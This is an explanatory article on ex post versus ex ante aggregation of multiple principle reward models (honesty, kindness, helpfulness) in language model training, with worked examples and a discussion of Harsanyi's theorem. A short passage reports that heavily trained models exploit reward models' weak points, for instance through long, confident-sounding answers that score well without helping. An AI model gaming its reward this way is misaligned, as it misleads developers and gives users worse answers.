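# Combining principle reward models before or after averaging: ex post and ex ante aggregation in language model training

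## Two ways to combine the scores of several reward models

Ex post aggregation and ex ante aggregation are two procedures for training a language model against several reward models at once. A reward model, usually itself a language model, gives a response to a prompt a numerical score for how good it is. Developers often use several, such as one for honesty and another for harmlessness, and need a rule to combine their scores into a single number. Ex post aggregation applies the rule to the scores of each response, then averages the results. Ex ante aggregation first averages each reward model's scores over the responses the language model might give, then applies the rule to those averages. The terms, which economists use, are Latin for "after the event" and "before the event", where the event is the sampling of a response. The two procedures are equivalent if the rule is a weighted sum,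 but other rules, such as taking the lowest score, can produce language models that behave differently.

### Training on reward

A language model gives every possible response to a prompt some probability, and the software that runs it draws one response according to those probabilities. Researchers call this distribution over responses the policy, written π.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers use a reward model to train a language model that already answers questions in the expected format. They take a prompt from a training set, have the model generate a batch of responses, and score each one with the reward model. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely, and the process repeats. This is simpler than most reinforcement learning, where an action changes the situation that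 follows, as it does for a robot. Here an episode usually consists of one prompt and one response, and the reward model scores the complete response.

The quantity that this loop pushes up is the expected reward, the average score of the policy's responses:

J(π) = E[r(y)], with the response y drawn from π.

The average weights each response's score by its probability. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) treat algorithms from the early REINFORCE to the current GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) as ways of raising this average. GRPO generates several responses to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's mean more likely.

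Reward models are imperfect stand-ins for what people want, and a model under heavy training finds their weak points. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding responses that score well without helping anyone more. Developers therefore usually subtract a charge for straying from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. The full objective is

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref),

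where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities have moved and β sets the strength of the charge. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point; a small one leaves it freer to chase reward.

### Why developers split the reward

The training loop needs only one reward model, and many systems have used just one, trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. DeepMind's dialogue system Sparrow was an early exception. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes its two separate reward models, one that scored responses by human preference and one that estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule.

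*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) gives practical reasons for going further. Language models used as graders were more accurate on a narrow question, such as whether a response contains an apology, than on rating a response against a long policy document. Narrow rules also left less to annotators' discretion. In one experiment on requests about self-harm, some annotators had favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country, and correcting such a habit in human data often means collecting new labels. Adding the rule-based scores to an ordinary helpfulness reward produced a model that scored 97.1 on a measure combining safety and usefulness, against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

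Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained a separate model for each of about a dozen principles, including factuality, toxicity, empathy and conciseness. When Williams fitted weights to a dataset of human choices, the sycophancy model got a negative weight because people had tended to prefer the more sycophantic responses. A single reward model trained on the same choices would have learned that bias too. With separate models, a developer can set the sycophancy weight to zero without retraining any of them.

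A principle reward model scores a response by how well it meets one stated principle. Here r_1, ..., r_n are n such models.

The split can also be read as a hedge against moral uncertainty. A developer who is unsure which moral view is correct can give each view its own reward model and train on a mixture. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) applied this idea to simple simulated agents, with one reward function for each ethical theory, weighted by credence, the degree of belief that the theory is right. Adding up the weighted rewards gives undue influence to theories with larger numbers, such as one that counts in "micro-utils" rather than "utils", and it is unclear what common scale utilitarianism and rule-based ethics could share. Any rule that compares scores across reward models directly, including taking the minimum, also depends on their scales.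 The hedging reading fits some principles better than others, since honesty and harmlessness might represent rival moral views, but conciseness is hard to see as one.

### Combining before or after the average

Let f be the aggregation rule, the function that turns n scores into one number. Let J_i(π) be the expected reward from the i-th principle reward model. The two procedures are then:

Ex post: E[f(r_1(y), ..., r_n(y))]

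Ex ante: f(J_1(π), ..., J_n(π))

Both methods use the same scores and the same rule for combining them, but ex post aggregation applies the rule before averaging and ex ante aggregation applies it after. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, which deals with several rewards at once, the ex post quantity is called expected scalarised returns and the ex ante quantity is called scalarised expected returns.

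Researchers in that branch usually choose between the two orders by how often the policy will run. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale et al., 2024) recommends the ex post order when the outcome of each episode matters and the ex ante order when the average over many episodes matters. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten et al., 2021) gives the example of a power plant under pollution limits. If the regulator caps emissions over the whole year, a clean day can offset a dirty one, so the ex ante order fits. If the regulator fines the plant for every day above the limit, the ex post order fits. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre et al., 2026) contrasts a company that processes thousands of videos a day and cares about its average costs with a patient who will go through a treatment once. A language model resembles both cases, since a company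 serves it to millions of people and each of them reads one response at a time.

Hayes and colleagues observed that most multi-objective research had studied the ex ante order. Language model training, by contrast, leads naturally to the ex post order, because algorithms such as GRPO need one number for each sampled response. Williams uses this order, placing f inside the expectation, and tests rules including the minimum, a lower quantile and a product.

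For a weighted sum the choice disappears, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

E[w_1 r_1(y) + ... + w_n r_n(y)]

= w_1 J_1(π) + ... + w_n J_n(π).

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, write out this identity for language models with the KL penalty included. The penalty depends on the policy and not on any reward model's scores, so it stays outside the sum in both lines and the identity still holds. *AETDICE* (2026) notes that scalarising and averaging no longer commute once f is nonlinear, so the two objectives can differ.

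Weighted sums remain the usual choice. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes the standard approach as adding up each response's weighted rewards before GRPO compares responses, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) calls linear aggregation the default for rubric rewards, in which a judge model scores a response against a written list of criteria. The same paper adds that nonlinear rules are also common, and the reason is a weakness of weighted sums. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a weighted sum lets a response that misses a critical criterion win back the lost reward by meeting easier ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prevents this with a gate that sets the whole reward to zero if a response scores below one half on any criterion marked essential. Because this gate is nonlinear, combining the scores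 before averaging can give a different result from combining them after, so a developer who adopts the gate also chooses an order, perhaps without noticing.

### An example with three responses

Suppose someone asks a language model whether a novel is ready to send to publishers, and the novel is not ready. Two principle reward models, r_1 for honesty and r_2 for kindness, each score the response from 0 to 1. Only three responses are possible. Response A lists every fault bluntly and scores (1, 0). Response B offers warm praise, leaves out the faults, and scores (0, 1). Response C gently hints at a few problems and scores (0.4, 0.4).

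The table gives the value of four policies under the minimum in each order and under a sum with equal weights.

| Policy | Expected honesty | Expected kindness | Ex post minimum | Ex ante minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| A or B, half the time each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

With the minimum inside the average, A and B each have a value of 0 because each fails one principle completely. Mixing them does not help, since every draw still fails one principle. The best policy always gives C, for a value of 0.4. With the minimum outside the average, the even mix of A and B averages 0.5 on both principles and beats C. Under the sum, A, B and every mix of the two tie for first, and C comes last.

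We can check that no other mixture does better by letting a, b and c be the probabilities of the three responses. The ex post minimum is 0.4c, which is largest when c = 1. The ex ante minimum is min(a, b) + 0.4c. For any given c, it is largest when a = b, where it equals 0.5 − 0.1c, so the best value of c is zero. The sum is 1 − 0.2c, which is also largest when c = 0, but the split between A and B doesn't affect it.

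The disagreement depends on how good the compromise is. If C scores (0.6, 0.6), always giving C yields an ex post minimum and an ex ante minimum of 0.6 and a sum of 1.2, so C is best on all three measures. For the ex ante minimum and the sum, the turning point is a C that scores 0.5 on each principle. C has the highest ex post minimum as long as it scores above zero on both principles.

In the table, the two minimum columns differ only in the last row, which holds the only policy that randomises. For a fixed prompt, the two orders can differ only when the policy randomises. If a policy always gives the same response y, then J_i(π) is r_i(y), and applying f before or after the average yields the same number. (Across many prompts, the orders can differ even without randomising, because the averages mix responses to different prompts.) The dispute over the order is therefore partly about what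 randomising is worth. A person who receives A from the even mix gets the same blunt response as under a policy that always gives A. Under the ex post minimum, that response adds nothing to the policy's score, while the ex ante minimum credits the policy for doing equally well on honesty and kindness on average.

Related work suggests that whether randomising helps depends on whether scores are combined before or after averaging. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) model a language model that serves users whose tastes it only partly knows. They prove that a single fixed response is enough under ex post welfare, because a randomising policy is worth the weighted average of its responses, which cannot exceed the value of the best one. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) apply fairness rules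 to expected returns instead, and find that policies that randomise can be fairer than policies that do not.

Randomising does not always look better ex ante, however. The minimum favours even scores, and a rule that favours uneven scores reverses the effect. Hayes and colleagues use the sum of squares, x_1² + x_2², to compare two lotteries, which are choices whose outcomes have fixed probabilities. The first gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The second gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. Averaging before applying the rule gives the first lottery 18 and the second 12.02. Applying the rule before averaging gives them 19 and 19.4, so the second lottery scores higher because of its rare 10.

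The KL penalty complicates the example because it discourages a policy from settling on one response. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability and β is 0.1, training on the ex post minimum produces a policy that chooses C about 96% of the time, with A and B sharing the rest. Training on the average of the two scores or on the ex ante minimum produces a policy that chooses A and B about 42% of the time each and C about 16%. The agreement between these two methods depends on the reference policy giving A and B equal probability. If it gave A far more probability than B, training on the average would preserve the ratio between them, whereas training on the ex ante minimum would push it back towards balance.

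Some people think developers should add up the scores with fixed weights, so that the order of combining and averaging never matters. They can appeal to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites to justify adding up users' utilities in language model training. Others would average first, because they think the policy as a whole should do well on each principle, even if single responses serve one principle at the expense of another. Still others would combine first. They think each response has to be acceptable by itself, because a response is what a person receives.

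## How the two orders differ for the minimum, the quantile and the product

The gap between the two orders depends on the shape of the aggregation rule, and for a large family of rules its direction is fixed in advance. These are the concave rules. A rule f is concave if blending two sets of scores and then combining them gives at least as much as combining each set and then blending the results. For any sets of scores x and y, and any λ between 0 and 1,

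f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≥ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y).

The geometric mean of two scores, √(r_1 r_2), is 0.3 for both (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). It is 0.5 for their average, (0.5, 0.5).

Jensen's inequality extends this from two sets of scores to any probability distribution over them, and a policy is such a distribution. For a concave rule and any policy,

E[f(r_1(y), ..., r_n(y))] ≤ f(J_1(π), ..., J_n(π)).

The ex post value never exceeds the ex ante value when the rule is concave, and the inequality is reversed when the rule is convex, as with the sum of squares in Hayes and colleagues' lotteries.

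*Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) proves that several families of rules are concave, including weighted power means with q no greater than 1. A weighted power mean raises each score to the power q, takes their weighted average, and then takes the q-th root. It is the ordinary weighted average at q = 1, becomes the weighted geometric mean at q = 0, and approaches the minimum as q falls towards minus infinity.

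The ex post value is the smaller of the two, so a policy that scores well ex post must also score well ex ante, but the reverse does not always hold. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) chose the ex post order to avoid calling a policy fair when it is fair only on average and unfair in every episode.

In economics, Myerson (1981) linked curvature to timing in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, which studies functions that pick one outcome from any set of feasible ones. If such a function is linear and Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing, it must be utilitarian. If it is only concave, and dropping unchosen options never changes its choice, it must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. Myerson interpreted linearity and concavity in terms of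 whether welfare is analyzed before or after the uncertainty resolves.

Jensen's inequality compares the two values of a single policy, but it does not determine which policy scores highest under each order, because that depends on how the gap between the values varies across policies. The three policies below all have an expected reward of 0.5 from each of two reward models. The steady policy always gives a response that scores (0.5, 0.5). The matched policy gives (0.9, 0.9) or (0.1, 0.1) with equal probability, and the crossed policy gives (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9) with equal probability.

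| Rule | Steady, ex post | Matched, ex post | Crossed, ex post | All three, ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Geometric mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Natural log of the product | −1.39 | −2.41 | −2.41 | −1.39 |

The table has one column of ex ante values because these depend only on the averages, which are the same for all three policies. The ex post values differ from rule to rule, and for the product, one ex post value is higher than the ex ante value.

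### The minimum

The lower of two numbers is their mean minus half the distance between them. For scores of 0.9 and 0.5 the mean is 0.7, half the distance is 0.2, and the minimum is 0.5. Putting this identity inside or outside the average gives

E[min(r_1, r_2)] = (J_1 + J_2)/2 − E|r_1 − r_2|/2

min(J_1, J_2) = (J_1 + J_2)/2 − |J_1 − J_2|/2.

Both orders start from the same mean and subtract a penalty for disagreement between the reward models. The ex post penalty depends on how much the models disagree about each response, while the ex ante penalty depends on how much their average rewards differ.

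Suppose a policy gives two responses with equal probability, and two reward models score them (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7). The lower score is 0.5 for each response, so the ex post minimum is 0.5. The reward models' average scores are 0.7 and 0.6, so the ex ante minimum is 0.6. The ex ante minimum is higher because the first reward model scores one response higher and the second scores the other higher, so part of their disagreement cancels in the averages. If the second response scored (0.5, 0.3) instead, nothing would cancel. The averages would be 0.7 and 0.4, and both orders would give 0.4. With two reward models, the orders agree whenever the same one gives the lower score to every response.

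With more reward models, let r_k be the one with the lowest average. The gap between the orders is the average amount by which r_k's score exceeds the lowest score on the same response:

min(J_1, ..., J_n) − E[min(r_1, ..., r_n)] = E[r_k − min(r_1, ..., r_n)].

This gap between the ex ante and ex post minimum cannot be negative, which proves Jensen's inequality for the minimum directly. The gap can grow quickly with n. If n reward models score independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, every average is 0.5, so the ex ante minimum is also 0.5, while the ex post minimum is 1/(n + 1). That is 0.33 for two reward models and 0.08 for twelve. Real principles overlap, so the gap should be smaller in practice. Williams found fairly strong correlations between the feedback on some of the principles, although sycophancy correlated only weakly with the rest.

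When no available response does well on every principle, the ex post minimum can fail to distinguish between policies. Pardeshi and colleagues met this problem in allocating scarce resources, such as tutoring slots. Suppose there is one slot a week and two students, who would gain 1 and 3 from it. Whoever misses out gains nothing, so the ex post minimum is 0 under every allocation. The ex ante minimum is highest when the first student gets the slot with probability 3/4, which gives each student an expected gain of 0.75. Pardeshi and colleagues used the ex ante order partly because several common welfare functions become uninformative in this way when applied to realised utilities. The same problem arises in language model training when every response the model can produce to a prompt scores 0 on at least one principle. The ex post minimum is then 0 for all of them and provides no training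 signal on that prompt.

The order can also change how good a solution anyone can find. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) considers choosing a site for a facility from the locations that people report, using a truthful procedure, meaning one that gives nobody a reason to lie. Each person's cost is the distance to the site, so the aim is to keep the largest cost small, and Jensen's inequality reverses. If two people live at −1 and 1 on a line and a coin toss picks one of their homes, one of them always travels a distance of 2, so the expected maximum cost is 2. Each person expects to travel 1, so the maximum expected cost is 1. A site midway between them would give 1 under both orders. For any number of people on a line, a coin toss between the two outermost reports achieves the best possible maximum expected cost, but no truthful procedure can guarantee an expected maximum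 cost below 1.5 times the best possible. The advantage of taking expectations first disappears in spaces with many dimensions, where no truthful procedure does much better than twice the best cost in either order.

Williams also tests a soft minimum, an average that gives each score r a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), so that low scores count most. The temperature T sets how soft the rule is. For two scores, the soft minimum is concave only while they lie within about 2.4T of each other. Beyond that distance, raising the higher score can reduce the result. With T = 0.1, scores of (0.5, 0.74) give 0.520 and scores of (0.5, 0.9) give 0.507. The Kolm welfare function, another of the families that Pardeshi and colleagues cover, avoids both problems. With equal weights and the same temperature, it is −T log((exp(−r_1/T) + exp(−r_2/T))/2), which rises from 0.561 to 0.567 on the same two pairs.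 It is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants a soft minimum for which Jensen's inequality holds.

### Quantiles and the median

Williams's lower quantile and median are ordered weighted averages, which sort the scores from lowest to highest and then take a weighted sum, so each weight belongs to a rank and not to a particular reward model. *RIGA* (2023), a paper on interactive optimisation, notes that this family includes the minimum, the maximum, the median and every other order statistic. According to *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022), these averages are concave if the weights never increase from the lowest score to the highest. For three scores, the minimum meets this condition with weights (1, 0, 0). The median has weights (0, 1, 0) and does not meet it, and its gap between the two orders can be positive or negative.

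Suppose three reward models score a policy's responses (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) with equal probability. Each response has a median of 1, so the ex post median is 1. Each reward model's average is 2/3, so the ex ante median is 2/3. If the scores are instead (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each response has a median of 0, so the ex post median is 0. Each reward model's average is 1/3, so the ex ante median is 1/3.

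In the first mixture, every response fails one principle completely. These failures don't affect the ex post median, because two passes out of three are enough, but they lower the averages and therefore the ex ante median. Here the ex ante order is stricter, unlike with the minimum.

A lower quantile behaves similarly when there are many principles. With twelve scores, the one-third quantile is roughly the fourth-lowest score, so a response can score 0 on three principles without lowering the quantile. Suppose a policy scores 0 on three principles in each response and 1 on the rest. If the three vary so that each principle fails on a quarter of the responses, the ex post quantile is 1 and the ex ante quantile is 0.75. If the same three fail every time, both orders give 1. Neither order penalizes the policy for always neglecting the same three principles, and the ex ante order rewards this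 more than spreading the failures evenly.

The rubric gate, with its threshold of one half, is not concave either, and each order can give a positive reward to a policy that gets 0 under the other. Suppose there are two criteria, both essential, and a response earns the mean of its scores if it passes the gate and 0 otherwise. A policy that gives (0.9, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.9) with equal probability gets 0 ex post, because every response fails the gate, and 0.6 ex ante, because both averages pass. A policy that gives (0.7, 0.7) or (0.1, 0.1) with equal probability gets 0.35 ex post, because half its responses pass, and 0 ex ante, because both averages fail.

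### The product

For a product of two scores, the gap between the orders is exactly the covariance:

E[r_1 r_2] = J_1 J_2 + Cov(r_1, r_2).

The covariance is the average, over responses, of one score's deviation from its mean times the other's. It is positive if the scores tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Under the matched policy, both scores are 0.4 above average or both are 0.4 below, so the covariance is 0.16 and the ex post product is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. Under the crossed policy, the covariance is −0.16 and the ex post product is 0.09.

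Training on the ex post product can therefore raise the reward either by improving the averages or by making the scores rise and fall together. In practice, the covariance between scores can be positive or negative. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which adapts the GRPO algorithm to several rewards, notes that some qualities improve together across sampled outputs, while others trade off.

With three reward models there is a covariance term for each pair and one more term for all three together:

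E[r_1 r_2 r_3] = J_1 J_2 J_3 + J_1 Cov(r_2, r_3) + J_2 Cov(r_1, r_3) + J_3 Cov(r_1, r_2) + E[(r_1 − J_1)(r_2 − J_2)(r_3 − J_3)].

In the mixture of (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), the product of the averages is 8/27. The three pair terms add up to −6/27 and the last term is −2/27, so the total is 0. This matches the average of the products, which is 0 because every response contains a 0.

The covariance can be large enough to outweigh a loss on both principles. Suppose users ask a language model for the sources of various quotations, which it only half remembers. If it confidently names a source, it is right on half the prompts, scoring (0.9, 0.9) for helpfulness and honesty, and wrong on the other half, scoring (0, 0). If it says what it remembers and how unsure it is, it always scores (0.5, 0.5). Guessing therefore has a lower expected reward than caution from each reward model, 0.45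 against 0.5. The ex post product is still higher for guessing (0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405 against 0.25), while the ex ante product is higher for caution (0.25 against 0.45² = 0.2025).

When both scores equal x, the product is x². Because x² is convex, averaging the products over a gamble's possible outcomes gives a higher value than multiplying its average scores, even when the two reward models agree about every response. The geometric mean of two equal scores is x, so it has no such bias and gives the cautious response 0.5 and guessing 0.45 in both orders.

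Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, turns this into a requirement called Weak Pareto for Equal Risk. If everyone will end up equally well off whatever happens, the option that gives everyone more on average should be chosen. Fleurbaey was criticizing ex post rules that add up a concave function of each person's utility, because these can be more cautious than every person concerned. The raw product instead favors risks that neither reward model's scores justify. Minimums, quantiles and geometric means return x when every score is x (economists call a rule with this property an equally-distributed equivalent), so they meet the requirement in either order.

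Another advantage of the geometric mean is that the reward models do not need to be on a common scale. Fan and colleagues point out that multiplying all of one reward model's scores by a positive constant does not change which policy maximises the geometric mean. This holds in both orders, because the constant factors out of the average. Adding a constant, however, can change which policy is best, and the scores must not be negative.

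*C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to design molecules, uses the ex post order. It combines each molecule's scores with a geometric mean before GRPO compares the molecules. The stated reason is that the geometric mean smoothly approximates the minimum. The approximation is accurate when a score is close to 0, and less so otherwise. With eleven scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1, the minimum is 0.1 and the geometric mean is 0.75. A geometric mean will therefore not let the lowest score dominate when a developer has a long list of principles.

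### The logarithm of the product

Developers often take the logarithm of a product, partly because sums are easier to work with. In the ex post order this changes the objective, because the logarithm goes inside the average:

E[log(r_1 r_2)] = E[log r_1] + E[log r_2].

The right-hand side is the sum of two expected rewards, one from the reward model log r_1 and one from log r_2, so it doesn't depend on how the scores are paired within a response. This is why the matched and crossed policies both get −2.41 in the table, although every crossed response does badly on one principle and half of the matched responses do well on both. The ex ante version, log J_1 + log J_2, is −1.39 for all three policies. The gap between the orders comes entirely from how much each reward model's scores vary, considered separately.

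The logarithm is also more cautious than the geometric mean. Suppose guessing a source scored (0.9, 0.9) when right and (0.2, 0.2) when wrong. The expected score under both reward models would then be 0.55 for guessing and 0.5 for caution, but the expected log would be −1.71 for guessing and −1.39 for caution. This is the excessive caution that Fleurbaey objected to. The logarithm of a score of exactly 0 is minus infinity, so even a one-in-a-million chance of a zero would rule out a policy.

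Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) nevertheless give a principled argument for the log in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They call a response good on a principle if people would prefer it to a reference response. A standard reward model, trained on pairs of responses, estimates the probability that a response is good as σ(r − r_ref), where r and r_ref are the scores of the response and the reference, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The sum of the logs of these probabilities is the log of their product. If the judgements on different principles are independent given the prompt and response, that product is the probability that the response is good on every principle.

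Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each of two principles with one that beats it with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The raw reward scores add up to about 4.39 for both, so a plain sum ranks them equally, but the products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45. With the KL penalty at strength 1, training on the sum of the logs makes the balanced response about 1.8 times as likely, relative to the other, as it was under the reference policy. The probabilities are never exactly 0, so the log never gives an infinite penalty, although it keeps falling as a response gets worse. The weak point is the assumption that judgements on different principles are independent, which they need because separate reward models don't measure how the judgements interact.

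The log and the product rank single responses in the same order, because a larger product always has a larger log. They differ only in how they rank policies that mix responses.

### Changing the scale of the combined score

The product, the geometric mean and the log of the product are increasing functions of one another. Whether it matters which one a developer uses depends on the order. Let g be any increasing function, and suppose training may choose any policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy stays within a fixed budget. The budget depends only on the policies, so changing the rule does not affect which ones are allowed. Ex ante, if

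f(J_1(π), ..., J_n(π)) > f(J_1(π'), ..., J_n(π')),

then applying g to both sides keeps the inequality, and the same policy wins. For the quotation example, caution beats guessing by 0.25 to 0.2025 under the product and by 0.5 to 0.45 under its square root. Ex post, g goes inside the average, and E[g(f(r))] is not in general g(E[f(r)]). Guessing wins by 0.405 to 0.25 under the product and loses by 0.45 to 0.5 under its square root.

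*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward function preserve which rankings. Multiplying the return by a positive number or adding a constant preserves the ranking of lotteries by expected return, but not every increasing change does. An ex post objective ranks policies as lotteries over combined scores, so choosing between a product and its square root affects how the objective treats risk. In the ex ante order, both rank policies the same way, so the choice can be made for convenience.

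This convenience is slightly reduced when training uses a KL penalty instead of a budget. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses the fact that maximising expected reward at a fixed KL level is equivalent to maximising it with a penalty of some strength β. Transforming the ex ante value changes which β corresponds to which KL level. For example, near a policy whose ex ante product is 0.64, a penalty of 0.1 on the geometric mean has the same effect as a penalty of 0.16 on the product. A developer who switches between them without adjusting β will get a policy closer to or further from the reference policy.

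The ex ante order also gives no protection if the change is to the individual reward models, because each J_i is an average of scores. Squaring the honesty scores in the quotation example changes the expected honesty reward from 0.45 to 0.405 for guessing and from 0.5 to 0.25 for caution, so guessing now scores higher on honesty. Gui and colleagues stress that learning reward models from comparisons often leaves this scale undetermined. For a single reward model, they score each response by the share of the reference policy's responses it would beat, which no increasing transform can change. A developer could do the same for each principle before combining the scores in either order.

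## The case for a weighted sum: Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

A developer who combines scores with a minimum or a product must choose whether to do so before or after averaging, and either choice gives up a property that a weighted sum keeps. The economist John Harsanyi identified these properties in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), a paper on how to rank social arrangements. He proved that only a weighted sum satisfies a set of requirements that many economists accept without much thought.

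### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem concerns lotteries whose prizes are outcomes for a whole group of people. It has three premises. First, each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, meaning we can assign each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average. Second, whoever ranks the lotteries on behalf of society also does so by expected utility, with separate numbers. The third premise, ex ante Pareto, is that if one lottery gives everyone at least as much expected utility as another, it is at least as good for society, and if it also gives someone more, it is better.

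Let U_i(p) be person i's expected utility from lottery p, and let W(p) be society's. The premises imply

W(p) = a_1 U_1(p) + ... + a_n U_n(p) + b,

where the weights a_1, ..., a_n are positive. Harsanyi's own Pareto premise was weaker, since it covered only the case in which everyone is indifferent. That is enough to get a weighted sum, but Harsanyi added in a note that ruling out negative weights takes one more postulate.

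Expected utility follows from four axioms, which *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains in plain language. Completeness and transitivity make the ranking consistent, and continuity rules out sudden jumps as probabilities change. Independence is the axiom that matters here. If one lottery is better than another, adding the same chance of a third lottery to both does not change which is better.

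With two people, a drawing shows why a sum follows. Plot each lottery as a point whose coordinates are the two people's expected utilities. An even chance of two lotteries lies halfway between their points, so the points for all possible lotteries fill a polygon whose corners are outcomes that happen for certain. Lotteries at the same point leave everyone indifferent, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good, and society's ranking depends only on the position of the point. Because society uses expected utility, the value of a mixture is the same mixture of the values:

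W(αu + (1 − α)v) = αW(u) + (1 − α)W(v).

W therefore changes at a constant rate along any straight line inside the polygon. Its graph is a plane, so W is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. By ex ante Pareto, W also rises whenever one person gains and the other loses nothing, so both weights are positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem another way, by comparing a lottery in which two people win or lose together with one in which exactly one of them wins. The matched and crossed policies of the previous section have this structure. Both reward models average 0.5 under each policy, so ex ante Pareto makes the two policies equally good. By expected utility,

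W(0.9, 0.9) + W(0.1, 0.1) = W(0.9, 0.1) + W(0.1, 0.9).

Rearranged, this means that raising the first score from 0.1 to 0.9 adds the same amount to W whether the second score is high or low. A minimum violates this, because raising the first score adds nothing when the second is 0.1.

### Reward models in place of people

In *Randomization and Fairness*, Segal describes Harsanyi's society as one that can choose any of several allocations, and therefore any lottery over them. A language model answering a prompt is in the same position. Its possible responses correspond to the allocations, its policy π to the lottery, and the principle reward models to the people. The score r_i(y) is then the utility of an outcome, and the expected reward J_i(π) is the expected utility of a lottery.

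The premise about individuals then holds by definition, because J_i(π) is an average of scores. But if r_1 measures honesty, the definition requires a response that scores 0.5 to be exactly as good for honesty as an even chance of a response that scores 1 or one that scores 0. Training a reward model on pairs of responses does not test whether this is true.

A nonlinear rule must break one of the other two premises, and the order of averaging and combining determines which. Ex ante aggregation breaks expected utility for the policy as a whole. Of the three responses to the novelist, A scores (1, 0) and B scores (0, 1), so the ex ante minimum is 0 for a policy that always gives A and for one that always gives B. By independence, a policy that gives each half the time should also be worth 0, but its ex ante minimum is 0.5. Ex ante aggregation does keep ex ante Pareto if f rises whenever one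 average rises and none falls, as the product does when the averages are positive. The minimum meets only a weaker requirement, because it does not rise when a gain leaves the lowest average unchanged.

Ex post aggregation is consistent with expected utility theory, since E[f(r_1(y), ..., r_n(y))] is the expected utility when each response y has utility f(r_1(y), ..., r_n(y)). But it can violate ex ante Pareto. The ex post minimum ranks always giving C above the even mix of A and B, although the mix has higher expected honesty and kindness (0.5 against 0.4 on both).

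Milder rules do the same. Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* compares an even chance of (9, 81) and (81, 9) with an even chance of (25, 64) and (64, 25), using a rule that adds the square roots of the two numbers. Each person expects 45 from the first lottery, which has more unequal results, and 44.5 from the second. The sum of square roots is 12 for either result of the first lottery and 13 for either result of the second, so the ex post order selects the second, from which both people expect less.

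The minimum already fails the strict version of ex ante Pareto, but weakening the condition does not avoid Harsanyi's theorem. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, argues this for an AI that acts for a group of people. (CEV, coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more.) The post assumes only that the AI follows strict unanimous preferences and that there are two options, C and D, such that everyone prefers C to D. If everyone is indifferent between A and B, add a small chance of C to A and the same chance of D to B. Everyone now prefers the modified A to the modified B, so the AI must too. As the chance shrinks to zero, continuity prevents the AI from preferring B to A. Swapping C and D shows that it cannot prefer A to B either. The AI must therefore be indifferent, which is Harsanyi's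 original premise.

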